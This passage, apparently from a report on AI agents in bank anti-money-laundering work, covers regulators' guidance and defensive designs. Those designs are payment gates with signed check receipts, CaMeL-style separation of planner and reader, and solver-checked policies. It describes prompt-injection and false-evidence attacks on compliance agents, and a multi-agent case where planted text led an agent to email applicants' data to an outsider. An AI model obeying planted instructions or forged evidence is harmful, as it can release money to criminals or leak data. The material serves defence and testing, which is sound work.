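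Missing reports also leave the police with less information. TD Bank handled more than $300 million in transactions for a property investment fraud between 2018 and 2023. FinCEN found that the bank began reporting them only after a law enforcement inquiry in 2021, and that those reports covered about 1% of the suspicious activity. The bank reported most of the rest in 2024. Earlier reports might not have stopped the fraud, but they would have given investigators a chance to act while people were still investing.

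## What bank supervisors expect when agents do compliance work

Bank examiners inspect a bank's systems and ask for its test results, so supervisors can press for changes before anyone exploits a weakness, whereas penalties come after a payment has gone wrong. For AI agents, US supervisors have so far preferred guidance to binding rules, while the EU's anti-money-laundering law includes a requirement for human involvement.

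### The April guidance left agents out

For 15 years, US examiners judged banks' models by guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in 2011. The agencies had statistical models in mind, such as those that estimate whether a borrower will repay. In 2021 they added a statement on how its principles applied to anti-money-laundering systems.

On 17 April 2026, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), Bulletin 2026-13, replaced the 2011 guidance and rescinded the 2021 statement. The OCC issued it jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It covers complex quantitative methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates, but not simple arithmetic or fixed rules. It also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly.

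If a US bank were handling the 48,000-euro payment, the guidance would cover only part of its system. It would exclude the monitoring rule that flagged the payment, because that rule is fixed, but cover a machine-learning model that ranked the alert by risk. It would also exclude the agent that investigates the alert, although the agent has the most discretion and reads the most text written by the customer.

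The OCC has ruled out supervisory criticism of a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, even when the bank's models fall within it. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. In its press release, the OCC (2026) describes the change as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and focus examinations on risk.

ProSight's *The OCC's two-sided AI warning for banks* quotes the OCC's spring risk report, which lists cybersecurity threats, the difficulty of validating systems, and "data poisoning" (corrupting the data an AI system learns from or relies on) among the challenges of newer AI. The report found that banks mostly used generative and agentic AI for productivity and customer service, with a person accountable for the results, so an agent that closes alerts by itself goes well beyond typical use.

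The agencies promised to ask the public "in the near future" for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. They had not done so by mid-June, according to DefenseStorm (2026), a security company that serves banks. Such a request only invites comments, so any binding rule would come some time after it.

### "Super Intelligence" and the November framework

The OCC addressed the subject again on 4 November in Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The bulletin uses the term for AI in general, although it normally means AI far more capable than people. According to a footnote, Executive Order 14434 introduced the term in September 2026 for the technologies that US law had called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". An examiner who asks about a bank's "agentic SI" is therefore asking about ordinary AI agents.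 The OCC discloses in another footnote that it prepared the framework with help from AI, and that a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

The OCC's framework is a guide for examiners and sets no enforceable standard for banks. The OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), but it still expects them to operate safely and obey the law. If an examiner using the framework found that an agent released payments whenever a customer claimed to have a supervisor's approval, the examiner could object that the bank's anti-money-laundering controls were weak, without citing the framework.

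*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes each of the sixteen components of the OCC's framework. Seven bear directly on manipulation. The questions in the last column are examples of what an examiner could ask about the 48,000-euro payment and do not come from the OCC.

| Component | What it covers | Possible question |
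|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | The agent's tasks, data and powers, and when a person should take over | Can the agent close an alert with an unresolved near match? |
| Data governance | The quality and origin of data | Do the case notes show which words came from the importer? |
| Human oversight | Whether a person approves actions beforehand or monitors them | Does the analyst see the screening result or only a summary? |
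| Cybersecurity | Access, permissions and tools | Does the agent need the power to release payments? |
| Performance monitoring | Average results and rare, harmful events | Would anyone notice if near matches stopped appearing? |
| Testing | How thorough and independent the tests are | Has anyone tried a false approval on this agent? |
| Operational resilience | Detecting, containing and repairing failures | Who can switch the agent off, and which old cases would the bank re-check? |

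An examiner can compare the agent's actions with a written statement of permitted use. If the bank has written that the agent may close an alert only when all five checks are clean, closing one with an unresolved near match is a breach, whatever the importer told the agent. The statement can't prevent a breach, so the examiner would also need to see the tool logs to check whether the agent followed it.

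The OCC distinguishes two kinds of human oversight. A "human in the loop" reviews and approves an action before it happens, as the analyst does with the 48,000-euro payment. A "human on the loop" monitors the agent and can step in. If the importer sent 4,800 euros instead and every check came back clean, the agent could close the alert itself, with at most a human on the loop. That person can't do much if the money leaves within seconds, so a bank should use this arrangement mainly for actions it can reverse. Approval in advance only helps if the analyst catches the agent's mistakes, which is far from certain.

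In a cybersecurity review, examiners may treat an agent's permissions and tools as part of its attack surface, meaning everything an attacker could exploit. Limiting them works well against planted instructions, because an agent with no tool for releasing payments can't release one, whatever the planted text says. It does little against false evidence. If a supplier's papers name the wrong director, the agent can approve the payment using only the permissions it should have. An examiner who thought of manipulation only as a cybersecurity problem would probably miss this. Asking where the director's name came from would be more likely to reveal it.

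In an essay on AI in bank supervision, the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) recommends red teaming, in which testers attack a system as a criminal would, to find weaknesses such as malicious instructions hidden in documents. Tests of a compliance agent should also include forged papers, false approvals and repeated requests, because an agent that resists hidden instructions may still give in to someone posing as a colleague.

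The framework counts independent challenge, along with internal audit, as part of the evidence that controls keep working. The older model guidance called for something similar, "effective challenge," in which objective, informed people examine a model critically and have enough influence to get it changed. For a compliance agent, someone outside the team that runs it could reinvestigate a sample of closed alerts from the original records. A reviewer who read only the agent's findings would probably agree with them, because a misled agent can still write a convincing report.

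The framework also covers outside agents that deal with a bank through the bank's channels. The importer might soon have an AI agent, which could ask about a held payment hundreds of times. This could happen without any dishonest intent, simply because the importer told the agent to get the payment released. A bank that limits repeat requests should therefore count them per customer rather than per conversation.

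### Which risk tier the agent belongs in

The framework gives an example of how to sort uses of AI into risk tiers. The OCC suggests basing the tier on the possible consequences, how much of the decision the bank hands over to the AI, and how closely people oversee it, rather than on how advanced the technology is. By this reasoning, a simple rule-following agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Other factors include whether the bank can reverse an action and how broad the agent's permissions are.

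The agent in the 48,000-euro case belongs in a high tier. It can close some alerts on its own, and closing one releases money that the bank may never recover. It also relies heavily on documents from people who want the payment to go out. It could only make a recommendation on this payment, but the bank has to classify the agent by the most it can do in any case.

How much a misled agent can release depends on how the bank enforces the 25,000-euro limit. If ordinary software reads the amount from the payment order and sends anything above the limit to an analyst, the agent can release up to 25,000 euros at a time. If the agent reads the amount from an invoice and decides whether the limit applies, a false invoice could bypass the limit, so the bank should rate the agent as if it could release a payment of any size. In general, a safeguard should lower an agent's tier only if the safeguard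 would still work after someone had misled the agent.

The same model would belong in a lower tier if it only collected documents for an analyst. It would move up again if the analyst stopped opening the documents and relied on its summary, even with no change to the software. A bank that sets the tier only once, at launch, would miss this. The OCC's framework allows for reassessment after material changes, and a change in how analysts work should count as one.

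### State examiners and smaller banks

The OCC's framework applies only to the banks it supervises. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). In September their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers, which state examiners may use. A state-chartered bank and a national bank that buy the same agent could therefore face different questions about it.

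Since February 2026, the OCC has also used streamlined anti-money-laundering examination procedures for national banks with up to $30 billion in assets. FindKnowDo's *OCC Continues to Reform Community Bank Supervision and Examination* notes that examiners can now rely more heavily on a bank's independent testing if they find it satisfactory. But a tester who only checks that each closed alert has a complete file would pass an agent that a customer had misled into screening the wrong director's name, because the file would still be complete and the screening result clean. The examiner might then rely on that test and miss the problem too. Whether the independent tester has tried to mislead the agent therefore matters a great deal at these banks.

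### FinCEN's proposal

FinCEN, which writes the regulations under the Bank Secrecy Act, proposed in April 2026 to make effectiveness the standard for a bank's anti-money-laundering programme. The proposal would keep requiring independent testing, give banks credit for using AI that makes their programmes more useful, and limit enforcement against banks that have properly established a programme. The existing regulations still apply until FinCEN issues a final rule.

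An effectiveness standard makes sense, because a bank can complete a lot of paperwork without catching any criminals. But effectiveness is hard to measure, because a bank seldom learns which of its closed alerts involved money laundering. Speed and the number of closed cases are easy to measure, but an agent that customers can manipulate will do well on both. A bank could get a better measure by sending invented customers through the system, some with forged papers or names that match sanctions lists, and counting how many of those the agent stops. Starling would have found its screening error years earlier if it had run this test with a few listed names.

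Supervisors could use the same test to decide which banks deserve credit for using AI. A bank would need to show that its agent catches more of the planted cases than its analysts did, because an agent that is only faster cuts the bank's costs without improving its programme.

The limits on enforcement would probably matter most when a bank has designed its programme well and somebody manipulates the agent anyway. If one importer deceives the agent once, few people would want FinCEN to penalise the bank, and the proposal could reassure banks that are reluctant to try useful tools for fear of a single mistake. The right response is less clear if the same planted text works in a thousand files. The programme might still look sound on paper, but it would have stopped working, and a limit that protected the bank in that case would weaken its reason to keep testing the agent. The proposal also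 covers only the Bank Secrecy Act, so the bank would remain strictly liable under US sanctions law if one of those payments reached a sanctioned person.

### Human intervention in EU law

European supervisors are examining the same risks. *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that regulators on both sides of the Atlantic were scrutinising banks' AI agents by October 2026. The main difference is that some EU requirements are binding.

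The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation of 2024, which applies from July 2027, lets banks make decisions with AI on three conditions. The system may use only data the bank gathered through customer due diligence. Certain decisions need "meaningful human intervention" to ensure that they are accurate and appropriate. The customer must be able to ask for an explanation of the decision and challenge it, unless the decision concerns a report of suspicion.

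The second condition covers decisions to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction (one outside a continuing customer relationship), and to increase or reduce the checks on a customer. The importer has an account, so its 48,000-euro payment isn't occasional, and the regulation doesn't appear to require a person to approve its release. A person would have had to be involved three weeks earlier, when the bank opened the account, and would have to be again if the bank decided to check the importer less closely. The requirement therefore protects more clearly against a customer talking an agent into opening an account than against an agent clearing the wrong alert.

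The other two conditions have mixed effects on manipulation. Limiting the data keeps some irrelevant text away from the agent, but not the documents that customers submit, because due diligence has to collect them. The right to an explanation helps honest customers whose names resemble those on a list, but it could also help dishonest customers learn which check stopped them and prepare better papers for the next bank. Banks could reduce this risk by explaining the reason for a decision without describing how the agent reached it.

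The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on uses that it lists as high-risk. The list includes systems that judge whether individuals are creditworthy, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. It does not include banks' anti-money-laundering checks as a separate item. An agent that investigates a furniture company's payments would therefore probably not be subject to the high-risk duties, even though a wrong decision could send money to a sanctioned person.

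In Hong Kong, the HKMA is pushing banks to adopt AI against financial crime. It encourages adoption more than the OCC's framework does and sets fewer fixed conditions than the EU's regulation.

### The dispute over binding rules

Supporters of flexible guidance argue that written rules don't suit a technology that changes this quickly. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in a speech that "supervisory guidance should not be a barrier" to banks trying new tools (reported in Tandem's *What are the regulators saying about artificial intelligence*, 2026). Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners can use existing tools to check that AI systems operate safely.

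American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts part of this argument, saying the OCC was right to stop applying the 2011 guidance rigidly to language models because doing so had slowed careful deployment. But it warns against "removing a framework without replacing it," because examiners will still ask questions and banks won't know what answers to prepare. It adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the 2011 guidance was legally a rule despite its label. The OCC's November framework has since made the likely questions clearer, but a bank might reasonably wonder how optional it is to answer them.

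Uncertainty also bothers people who want banks to use more agents. In a June letter to the Treasury secretary, Senator Mark Warner (2026) wrote that a lack of regulatory clarity "stifles innovation" and puts banks and their customers at risk. He asked the Treasury to bring interested groups together to work out a clearer position.

Better Markets (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wants binding rules. It told Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee that the April exclusion leaves banks to govern "the highest-risk, least-understood systems with no rulebook" and that the agencies should reverse it. It also wants the law to settle who is liable before banks come to depend on these systems, warning that ambiguity today "guarantees a larger crisis and reactive over-regulation tomorrow."

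A group of state attorneys general made a similar case to Congress in September. They want Congress to reverse the approach of the federal banking regulators, which had left AI agents out of their guidance (Pape (2026), *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). Some states also want to keep their own power to act. In a 2025 dispute over AI laws in general, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, said that every state "should be able to enact and enforce its own AI regulations" (Insurance Journal (2025)). Technology companies, including OpenAI and Google, have asked for national standards instead of different laws in 50 states.

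For manipulation in particular, both sides have a good argument. A rule that named a technical defence could soon do more harm than good. For example, if the agencies had required banks to install the best filter in Yang and colleagues' tests, banks would have had to keep using a tool that missed many attacks and often flagged honest requests. Examiners can change their questions much faster than an agency can change a rule.

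Supervisory guidance relies on banks wanting to find their own weaknesses, and their incentives to look are weak. A bank that holds suspicious payments annoys customers immediately, while one that releases them may never find out that it helped a criminal. Banks also have little reason to consider the risks they create for each other. Better Markets worries that many banks will depend on a few dominant models and make the same mistakes together. A customer who finds text that manipulates one bank's agent could use it at every bank with the same model, and no single bank would bear all the harm.

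Regulators may do better with a narrow binding rule about results than a broad one about AI. For example, they could forbid a bank to release a flagged payment until it has a record of each legally required check, supplied by the service that ran it, and a verified approval wherever the bank's policy requires one. The rule would apply equally to an agent, an older program or a clerk, so new AI models wouldn't make it outdated. Some banks would have to rebuild their systems, and some honest customers would wait longer for their money. The rule also wouldn't stop an importer whose forged papers pass every check, so examiners would still need to ask where the bank gets its information.

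## Enforcing required checks outside the model

A bank can put a gate between the agent and the payment system to stop payments that lack a required check, without waiting for a binding rule. The gate is code outside the model, so it can hold the 48,000-euro payment until all five checks have run, even if the importer has completely misled the agent.

### Why the agent shouldn't decide

The case for a gate is a short argument:

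1. Text that the model reads can change its decision.
2. The people under review write some of that text.
3. Whether a required check happens must not depend on what those people want.
4. So something other than the model must decide whether the check has happened.

Text can still change a compliance agent's decision, even though planted instructions now rarely work against the best models. An agent is useful only if its decisions depend on the documents it reads, so a false statement in those documents can mislead it even if it ignores every planted instruction.

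A bank can reduce how much customer-written text its agent reads, for example by looking up a company's owners in a register instead of using the customer's declaration, but it can't remove all of it.

Facts about a customer, unlike the customer's wishes, can legitimately affect which checks apply. For example, a bank's policy may require fewer checks for a large listed company than for a three-week-old importer. But if a fact would remove a check, the bank has to get that fact from a source the customer doesn't control.

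The conclusion holds only if the replacement doesn't depend on the same text. The importer's messages could mislead a second model that reads them, or even ordinary code. At Unit21, the code that built the web search contained no model but still acted on what someone had typed into a name field. So the gate has to decide from data the customer can't write. The argument also covers only whether a check took place, not whether its result is correct.

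### A gate for the 48,000-euro payment

The gate relies on check receipts. The service that runs a check writes a receipt recording what it checked, which data it used and the result. The service signs the receipt with a cryptographic key that the agent doesn't have, so the agent can't forge a receipt or alter one without detection.

Each receipt also includes a fingerprint of the payment order, a short code that a program computes from the payer, payee, account number and amount. If any of these changes, the fingerprint changes too.

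| Required check | Who writes the receipt | What it records | What could still be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Registry lookup service | The register entry and the time of the lookup | What the company filed |
| Ownership | Document service | The papers compared and the owners they name | The papers, or the list of owners |
| Sanctions | Screening service | The names searched, the list version and any matches | The names |
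| Adverse media | Search service | The names searched, the number of pages found and any adverse ones | The names, or the news |
| Source of funds | Document service | The sums and dates in the contract and bank statement | The contract |

A model will often read the material for the adverse media and document checks, so the receipts for those checks should come from a service that the investigating agent can't instruct.

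The gate releases a payment *p* only under this rule:

**Release(*p*) ⇔ [∀*c* ∈ *C*: ∃*r* Valid(*r*, *c*, *p*)] ∧ [∀*t* ∈ *T*(*p*): ∃*s* Signed(*s*, *t*, *p*)] ∧ NoError(*p*)**

Each of the five required checks *c* in the set *C* needs a valid receipt *r*. Each manual-review trigger *t* in *T*(*p*), the set of triggers that apply to this payment, needs a person's signature *s*. A receipt is valid if the right service signed it, its fingerprint matches the payment as it now stands, and the check used current data. A signature counts if an authorised person approved this trigger for this fingerprint and the gate hasn't already used the signature for another release.

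The bank's two existing triggers, for large amounts and near matches, aren't quite enough. An ownership check produces a valid receipt even when it finds a hidden owner, so the gate also needs a trigger for any check that finds a problem.

NoError means that the gate could read everything it needed. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) includes the same condition in its gate for AI agents, because missing data can otherwise be mistaken for a favorable result. For example, "the screening found no near match" is technically true if the screening service returned nothing at all.

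In pseudocode, the gate looks like this:

```
release(order_id):
    lock the order and read it from the payment system
    fp = fingerprint(order)

    for each check in REQUIRED_CHECKS:
        if there is no genuine, current receipt for (check, fp):
            hold, and report the missing check

    for each trigger in active_triggers(order, receipts):
        if there is no unused signature for (trigger, fp):
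            hold, and send the case to a person

    mark the signatures as used
    send exactly this order

on any error: hold
```

In the honest run, the gate finds five valid receipts and two active triggers, one for the amount and one for the near match on the supplier's director. It holds the payment until the analyst has signed for both. The agent's finding may help the analyst, but it isn't an input to the rule, so a false finding can't release the payment by itself.

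A bank can handle authorised exceptions in the same way. If the head of compliance waives a step, she signs a waiver for this fingerprint, and the gate accepts the waiver in place of the receipt unless the law requires the check.

### When a receipt is missing or out of date

Suppose the importer convinces the agent that its previous bank has already verified the source of funds. The agent reports five clean checks, but the gate finds only four receipts and holds the payment. It then identifies the missing receipt so that the agent can run the check. In tests by Sankar and colleagues, agents recovered from 48 refused actions when the gate gave reasons for its refusals and from 34 when it didn't.

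The importer shouldn't see that explanation. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that an attacker who sees the details of a refused request can learn private information, whereas seeing only which tool the agent tried to use is harmless. A bank also must not tip off a customer about a suspicious activity report.

If someone changes the supplier's account number in the payment order an hour after all five checks have run, the fingerprint no longer matches any receipt or signature, so the payment needs new ones. The gate must also send exactly the order it examined. If a separate program read the order again a second later, a change made in that second would go unchecked. Sankar and colleagues' gate also records an approved action before it runs, so that an agent that gets no reply can't repeat it. A bank needs this too, or a lost confirmation could lead it to pay the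 48,000 euros twice.

Receipts can also go out of date even when the payment hasn't changed. If a government adds names to its sanctions list overnight, the bank has to screen the payment again. The analyst's signature should identify the match the analyst resolved, so that a new match needs a new signature. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to a programming agent, which can't publish code until security scans have covered every recent edit.

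If the screening service is down, the gate holds the payment. An expired time limit must never count as approval, as it did at American Express. The bank can prepare for outages by paying for a second screening supplier or by letting an analyst run the search by hand and sign the receipt. Otherwise every flagged payment, including lawful ones, waits until the service returns.

### Closing the ways around the gate

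A gate is useless if the agent can send money some other way. Palumbo and colleagues say their gate works only if every relevant action passes through it and the facts it uses match what happened.

To meet the first condition, the bank should give the agent a login that lets it read the case and request a release, but not send payments, edit orders or write to the store of receipts. The bank should also build the gate into the payment system instead of the agent's software, because tools often carry out any well-formed request. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes this as a way for agents to break policy silently. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports that the written policy for a simulated airline, which many researchers use for testing, includes two warnings that the booking system doesn't check the cancellation rules.

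The gate should compute triggers from source records so that it relies on accurate facts. It should read the amount from the payment order rather than an invoice, and the near match from the screening service's receipt rather than the agent's summary.

The bank can also fix the searches in advance. The agent supplies only a case number, and a program looks up the names, cleans them and sends them to the screening service. Planted text then can't redirect the search to somebody else. Investigators sometimes need an unplanned search, for example on a former director. The bank can allow these as long as they only add reasons to hold the payment and never replace the fixed searches.

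*Trident* (2026) applies a similar idea to the payment itself. In its example, an agent paying an emailed invoice can send money only to an account number from the company's own vendor records, so a false number in the email has no effect. The records don't contain the amount, so the system caps it. This works well for regular suppliers, but the importer has never paid its supplier and would have no record to use.

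### Keeping the planner away from the customer's text

A gate stops a misled agent from releasing a payment, but the agent can still waste an analyst's time or leave evidence out of its finding. Another group of designs tries to prevent customers from steering the agent at all. The best known is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe it, CaMeL splits the work between two models and a program:

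1. A planning model reads only the trusted request and writes the steps as a short computer program.
2. A reading model, which has no tools, extracts facts from untrusted documents.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan. It labels each extracted fact with its source and with who may see it, and doesn't show the facts to the planning model.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the security policy.

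In the importer's case, the planning model would write its plan before any model opened the supplier's papers, and the plan would include extracting the director's name and screening it. An instruction planted in those papers could change the extracted name, but it couldn't remove the screening step.

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) notes that CaMeL also reduced task completion, from 84% for an unprotected agent to 77% in CaMeL's main configuration, and that the loss ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points across six set-ups.

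CaMeL also treats the user as trusted, because it was designed for assistants that work for the person giving them instructions. A compliance agent may instead be talking to the person it is investigating, so a bank that adopts CaMeL has to treat its own policy as the trusted request and the importer's messages as untrusted text.

A fixed plan also suits investigations poorly, because the next step often depends on what the last one found. Nikolaou and colleagues' system checks the plan before it runs, for instance that approval always comes before the action that needs it, and returns any faulty plan to the model with an example of what could go wrong. This makes plans easier to correct, but the planner still can't react to what the documents contain.

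*Trident* lets the planner react a little by querying the reading model, but the planner receives only answers from a fixed list, such as yes or no. A program counts the bits of information that reach the planner this way and stops the flow at a set limit. A total limit of *n* bits gives an attacker at most 2ⁿ courses of action to choose from, so three bits allow at most eight. A third model writes the security policy without access to any untrusted text. On 45 tasks designed to depend on what the agent reads, the system completed 54% to 74% while under attack, depending on the model. No tested attack succeeded when a person reviewed the uncertain actions.

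However, a single wrong yes-or-no answer can be enough to defeat a compliance check. Suppose the planner asks whether the papers name more than one owner, and will check the second owner only if the answer is yes. A false "no" then makes the planner skip that check, even though no planted instruction reached it. A bank using such a system still needs a gate that determines from the bank's own records which checks are required.

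The separation can also fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. One agent fetched the data, which contained a planted instruction. A coordinating agent never acted on that instruction, but it included the summary in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

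Sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels fixed this weakness. In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and 0.0% with separate channels. A bank that uses different agents for document reading and sanctions screening could have the same weakness if the first agent's summary becomes part of the second agent's instructions.

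### Turning written policy into rules

A programmer can write the rule for five checks by hand, but a compliance manual may contain hundreds of conditions, so researchers have looked for ways to translate written policy into rules that software can enforce. In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025) turned policy documents into code that guards each tool. Several teams have since tried other methods.

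Palumbo and colleagues write their rules in Datalog, a logic language. One rule denies any protected call that has no approval. Their system records every message, tool call and result, and which of these could have influenced which, so it can block an action that depends on untrusted text even if several steps separate the two. An early version, PCAS, raised compliance with policy from 48% to 93%, according to *Before the Tool Call* (2026).

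The current version, called FORGE, reports different tests. In one, agents researching drug side effects needed a supervisor's approval before they could consult a government database. Without FORGE, they made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs. With it, they made none and still reached the right answer every time. In simulated customer service, FORGE raised the share of tasks completed from 74.7% to 81.5% for an airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for a shop, probably because agents that were refused an action often found a permitted way to finish the task.

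*Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) translates an airline's policy into logical constraints for Z3, a solver that searches for values that satisfy them. Before each tool call, Z3 checks whether the call could be consistent with the policy, and the system blocks the call if it could not. Over four runs of 50 tasks, the share of booking changes that were invalid fell from about half to 29%. The agent also made fewer correct changes, but it completed about as many tasks overall.

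Two features of this design pose risks for a bank. A language model reads the conversation and supplies the values that the solver checks, so a customer who misleads the model can get a correct proof based on false facts. The solver also permits a call if any possible values of the unknown facts would make it lawful, so if nobody has established whether a sanctions check took place, the solver may permit the call as though it had. A payment gate should release money only if the known facts are enough to show that the payment is lawful.

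Yu, Kim and Choi's system, NOMOS, avoids the first problem by accepting facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, not from the agent. If the user is the customer under review, a bank would also have to exclude the user's messages. The table compares these systems with Sankar and colleagues' system, whose rules come with a mathematical proof that the program enforces them as written. The figures come from different models and tests, so they don't show which system is best.

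| System | Who supplies the facts | Violations or attacks | Ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palumbo and colleagues | Recorded events and verified identities | Successful attacks fell from 14.1% to 0.9% | Tasks completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5% |
| Winston and colleagues | A language model reading the conversation | Invalid changes fell from about half to 29% | Tasks completed stayed about the same |
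| Yu, Kim and Choi | Tool results and the user's messages | Successful attacks fell from 46.5% to 0% | Tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 70.8% |
| Sankar and colleagues | The system's own records | Successful direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9% | Tasks completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5% |

The last figure is so poor because the agents in that test had permission only to read data, so they couldn't finish any task that required a change. How much a gate limits agents' work depends heavily on its settings.

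Translation is the weakest step in all of these systems. Winston and colleagues found that an automatic translation allowed cancellations within 24 hours of booking but never prohibited them afterwards, so the solver allowed late cancellations. A bank could make the same mistake with the sentence "a payment may go out if all five checks are clean", which doesn't strictly forbid releasing payments without five clean checks.

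Mistakes in the rules can also block legitimate work. Yu, Kim and Choi found that 37% of the rules a model extracted from the airline's policy, and 13% of those from a shop's, had structural faults. One rule required the agent to authenticate the customer before using any tool, including the tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could start. In a third policy, for a phone company, an instruction to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment became a ban on requesting payment for overdue bills. The team caught that error by replaying old conversations through the gate, where the rule blocked 47 of 49 legitimate requests.

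A bank has plenty of old cases to replay this way. It can also use tools such as the one in *Tether* (2026), which tries either to prove that a policy can never allow a stated bad outcome or to find a sequence of actions that leads to it. For example, the bank could test whether any sequence releases a payment without a sanctions receipt. People still have to read the rules, because a proof can't detect a requirement that nobody included. *Soteria* (2026), which verifies an agent's plans before they run, reports both wrong and missing rules in an audit of its own results.

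### Proof-Gated Signing

Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, compared a gate with model-based judges on the same transactions. The gate protects AI agents that control blockchain wallets. These wallets are programs, so they can cancel a transaction automatically if its result breaks a condition. Banks usually can't do this once a transfer has left, so only some of the findings apply to them.

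The gate works in four steps:

1. It simulates the proposed transaction on a copy of the blockchain and records what the wallet would gain and lose.
2. A solver checks that any loss stays within the owner's limits, even if prices differ by up to 0.5% from those assumed.
3. The gate works out conditions for the real transaction, such as a minimum amount that the payee must receive. The solver proves that any result that meets the conditions also respects the limits on losses.
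4. The wallet carries out the transaction and checks the conditions in a single step, and cancels everything if one fails.

The last step protects against changes between the check and the payment. For example, an attacker who controls a digital token can set its transfer fee to zero during the check and raise it to 90% just before the payment.

Ghosh ran 260 scripted scenarios. The gate prevented 131 of 140 harmful ones and allowed 117 of 120 harmless ones. In 50 of the harmful scenarios, the attacker changed something after the check but gained nothing, whereas a version of the gate without the final conditions failed in all 50. The nine attacks that got through all used many small trades, each within the limits. A $5,000 cap on total losses per session contained the damage.

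On a subset of 120 scenarios, Ghosh also asked a Claude model to judge each transaction, first from the request alone and then with the simulation's results. Each version prevented 58% of the attacks, compared with 93% for the gate. For some of the attacks, the table shows how many of five attempts each method stopped.

| Attack | Gate | Judge | Judge with simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice paid to the attacker | 5 | 3 | 3 |
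| Fake currency exchange | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Fake "bridge" to another blockchain | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Exchange's program replaced after the check | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Trade with no minimum price, exploited by another trader | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Many small losses | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The simulation made the judge worse at stopping the replaced program, because the simulation ran before the replacement and showed no problems. A signed receipt could similarly mislead a bank's analyst, who may trust a clean screening result without checking where the names came from.

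Ghosh then let two Claude models operate the wallet themselves. Each model attempted ten tasks once, and six of the tasks contained planted instructions. Both models ignored a false invoice and a fake exchange, but both proposed a deposit into the fake bridge, which the gate refused. The judges had allowed every equivalent deposit in the scripted tests. The smaller model also reported trying to follow two other planted instructions, but a separate safety filter stopped it before the gate received anything.

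The judges allowed the deposit to the fake bridge because it matched the task and looked ordinary. The gate blocked it because money would leave the wallet and nothing would come back. It would block a genuine bridge for the same reason, unless the owner had approved that bridge in advance. So the gate enforced a limit without detecting the fraud, and a simple list of approved recipients also stopped the deposit. These runs support fixed limits in general more than this particular design, whose main advantage is protection against changes made after the check.

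Ghosh designed both the gate and the attacks, so the success rates may not carry over to attacks designed by other people. An independent audit of the first draft found that the gate credited payees with the amount sent instead of the amount they received, which let an attacker keep the difference. A bank should therefore have outsiders test its gate as well as its agent.

### False evidence and questions of meaning

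If the supplier's papers gave the wrong director's name, the screening would still come back clean and produce a genuine receipt. The 48,000-euro payment would need a signature because of its amount, but a 20,000-euro payment would go out without one. The gate could require the director's name to come from a company register, which would stop a forged letterhead but not a false filing with the register.

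A gate also can't judge conditions that depend on meaning. In *PROBE* (2026), code could check 16 of the 20 policies written for a simulated flight-booking agent. The other four required judgement, for example about whether the customer had explicitly confirmed a booking. The share that requires judgement is probably larger in compliance. Code can confirm that the importer explained its deposit and that somebody assessed the explanation, but not that the explanation makes sense for a furniture business. The bank can require manual review for the most important of these questions, though each one gives analysts more work.

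### Lawful payments that the gate blocks

In the tests by Yu, Kim and Choi, a user asked an agent to pay the bill in a file. The gate blocked the payment because it allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or paid before, and this account number appeared only in the bill. The rule had stopped every attempt to pay the attackers' account, but it also blocked this ordinary request. It would also block the importer's first order from a new supplier.

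Even a low error rate can hold up many lawful payments. Suppose a bank flags 10,000 payments a month, 9,500 of them lawful, and its gate wrongly holds 2.5% of those, the rate at which Ghosh's gate refused harmless transactions. About 240 lawful payments would wait for human review each month. The rate can also rise with use. When Ghosh ran 200 harmless transactions across five longer sessions, the gate wrongly refused 13 of them (6.5%), mostly because ordinary trading costs had used up the loss limit.

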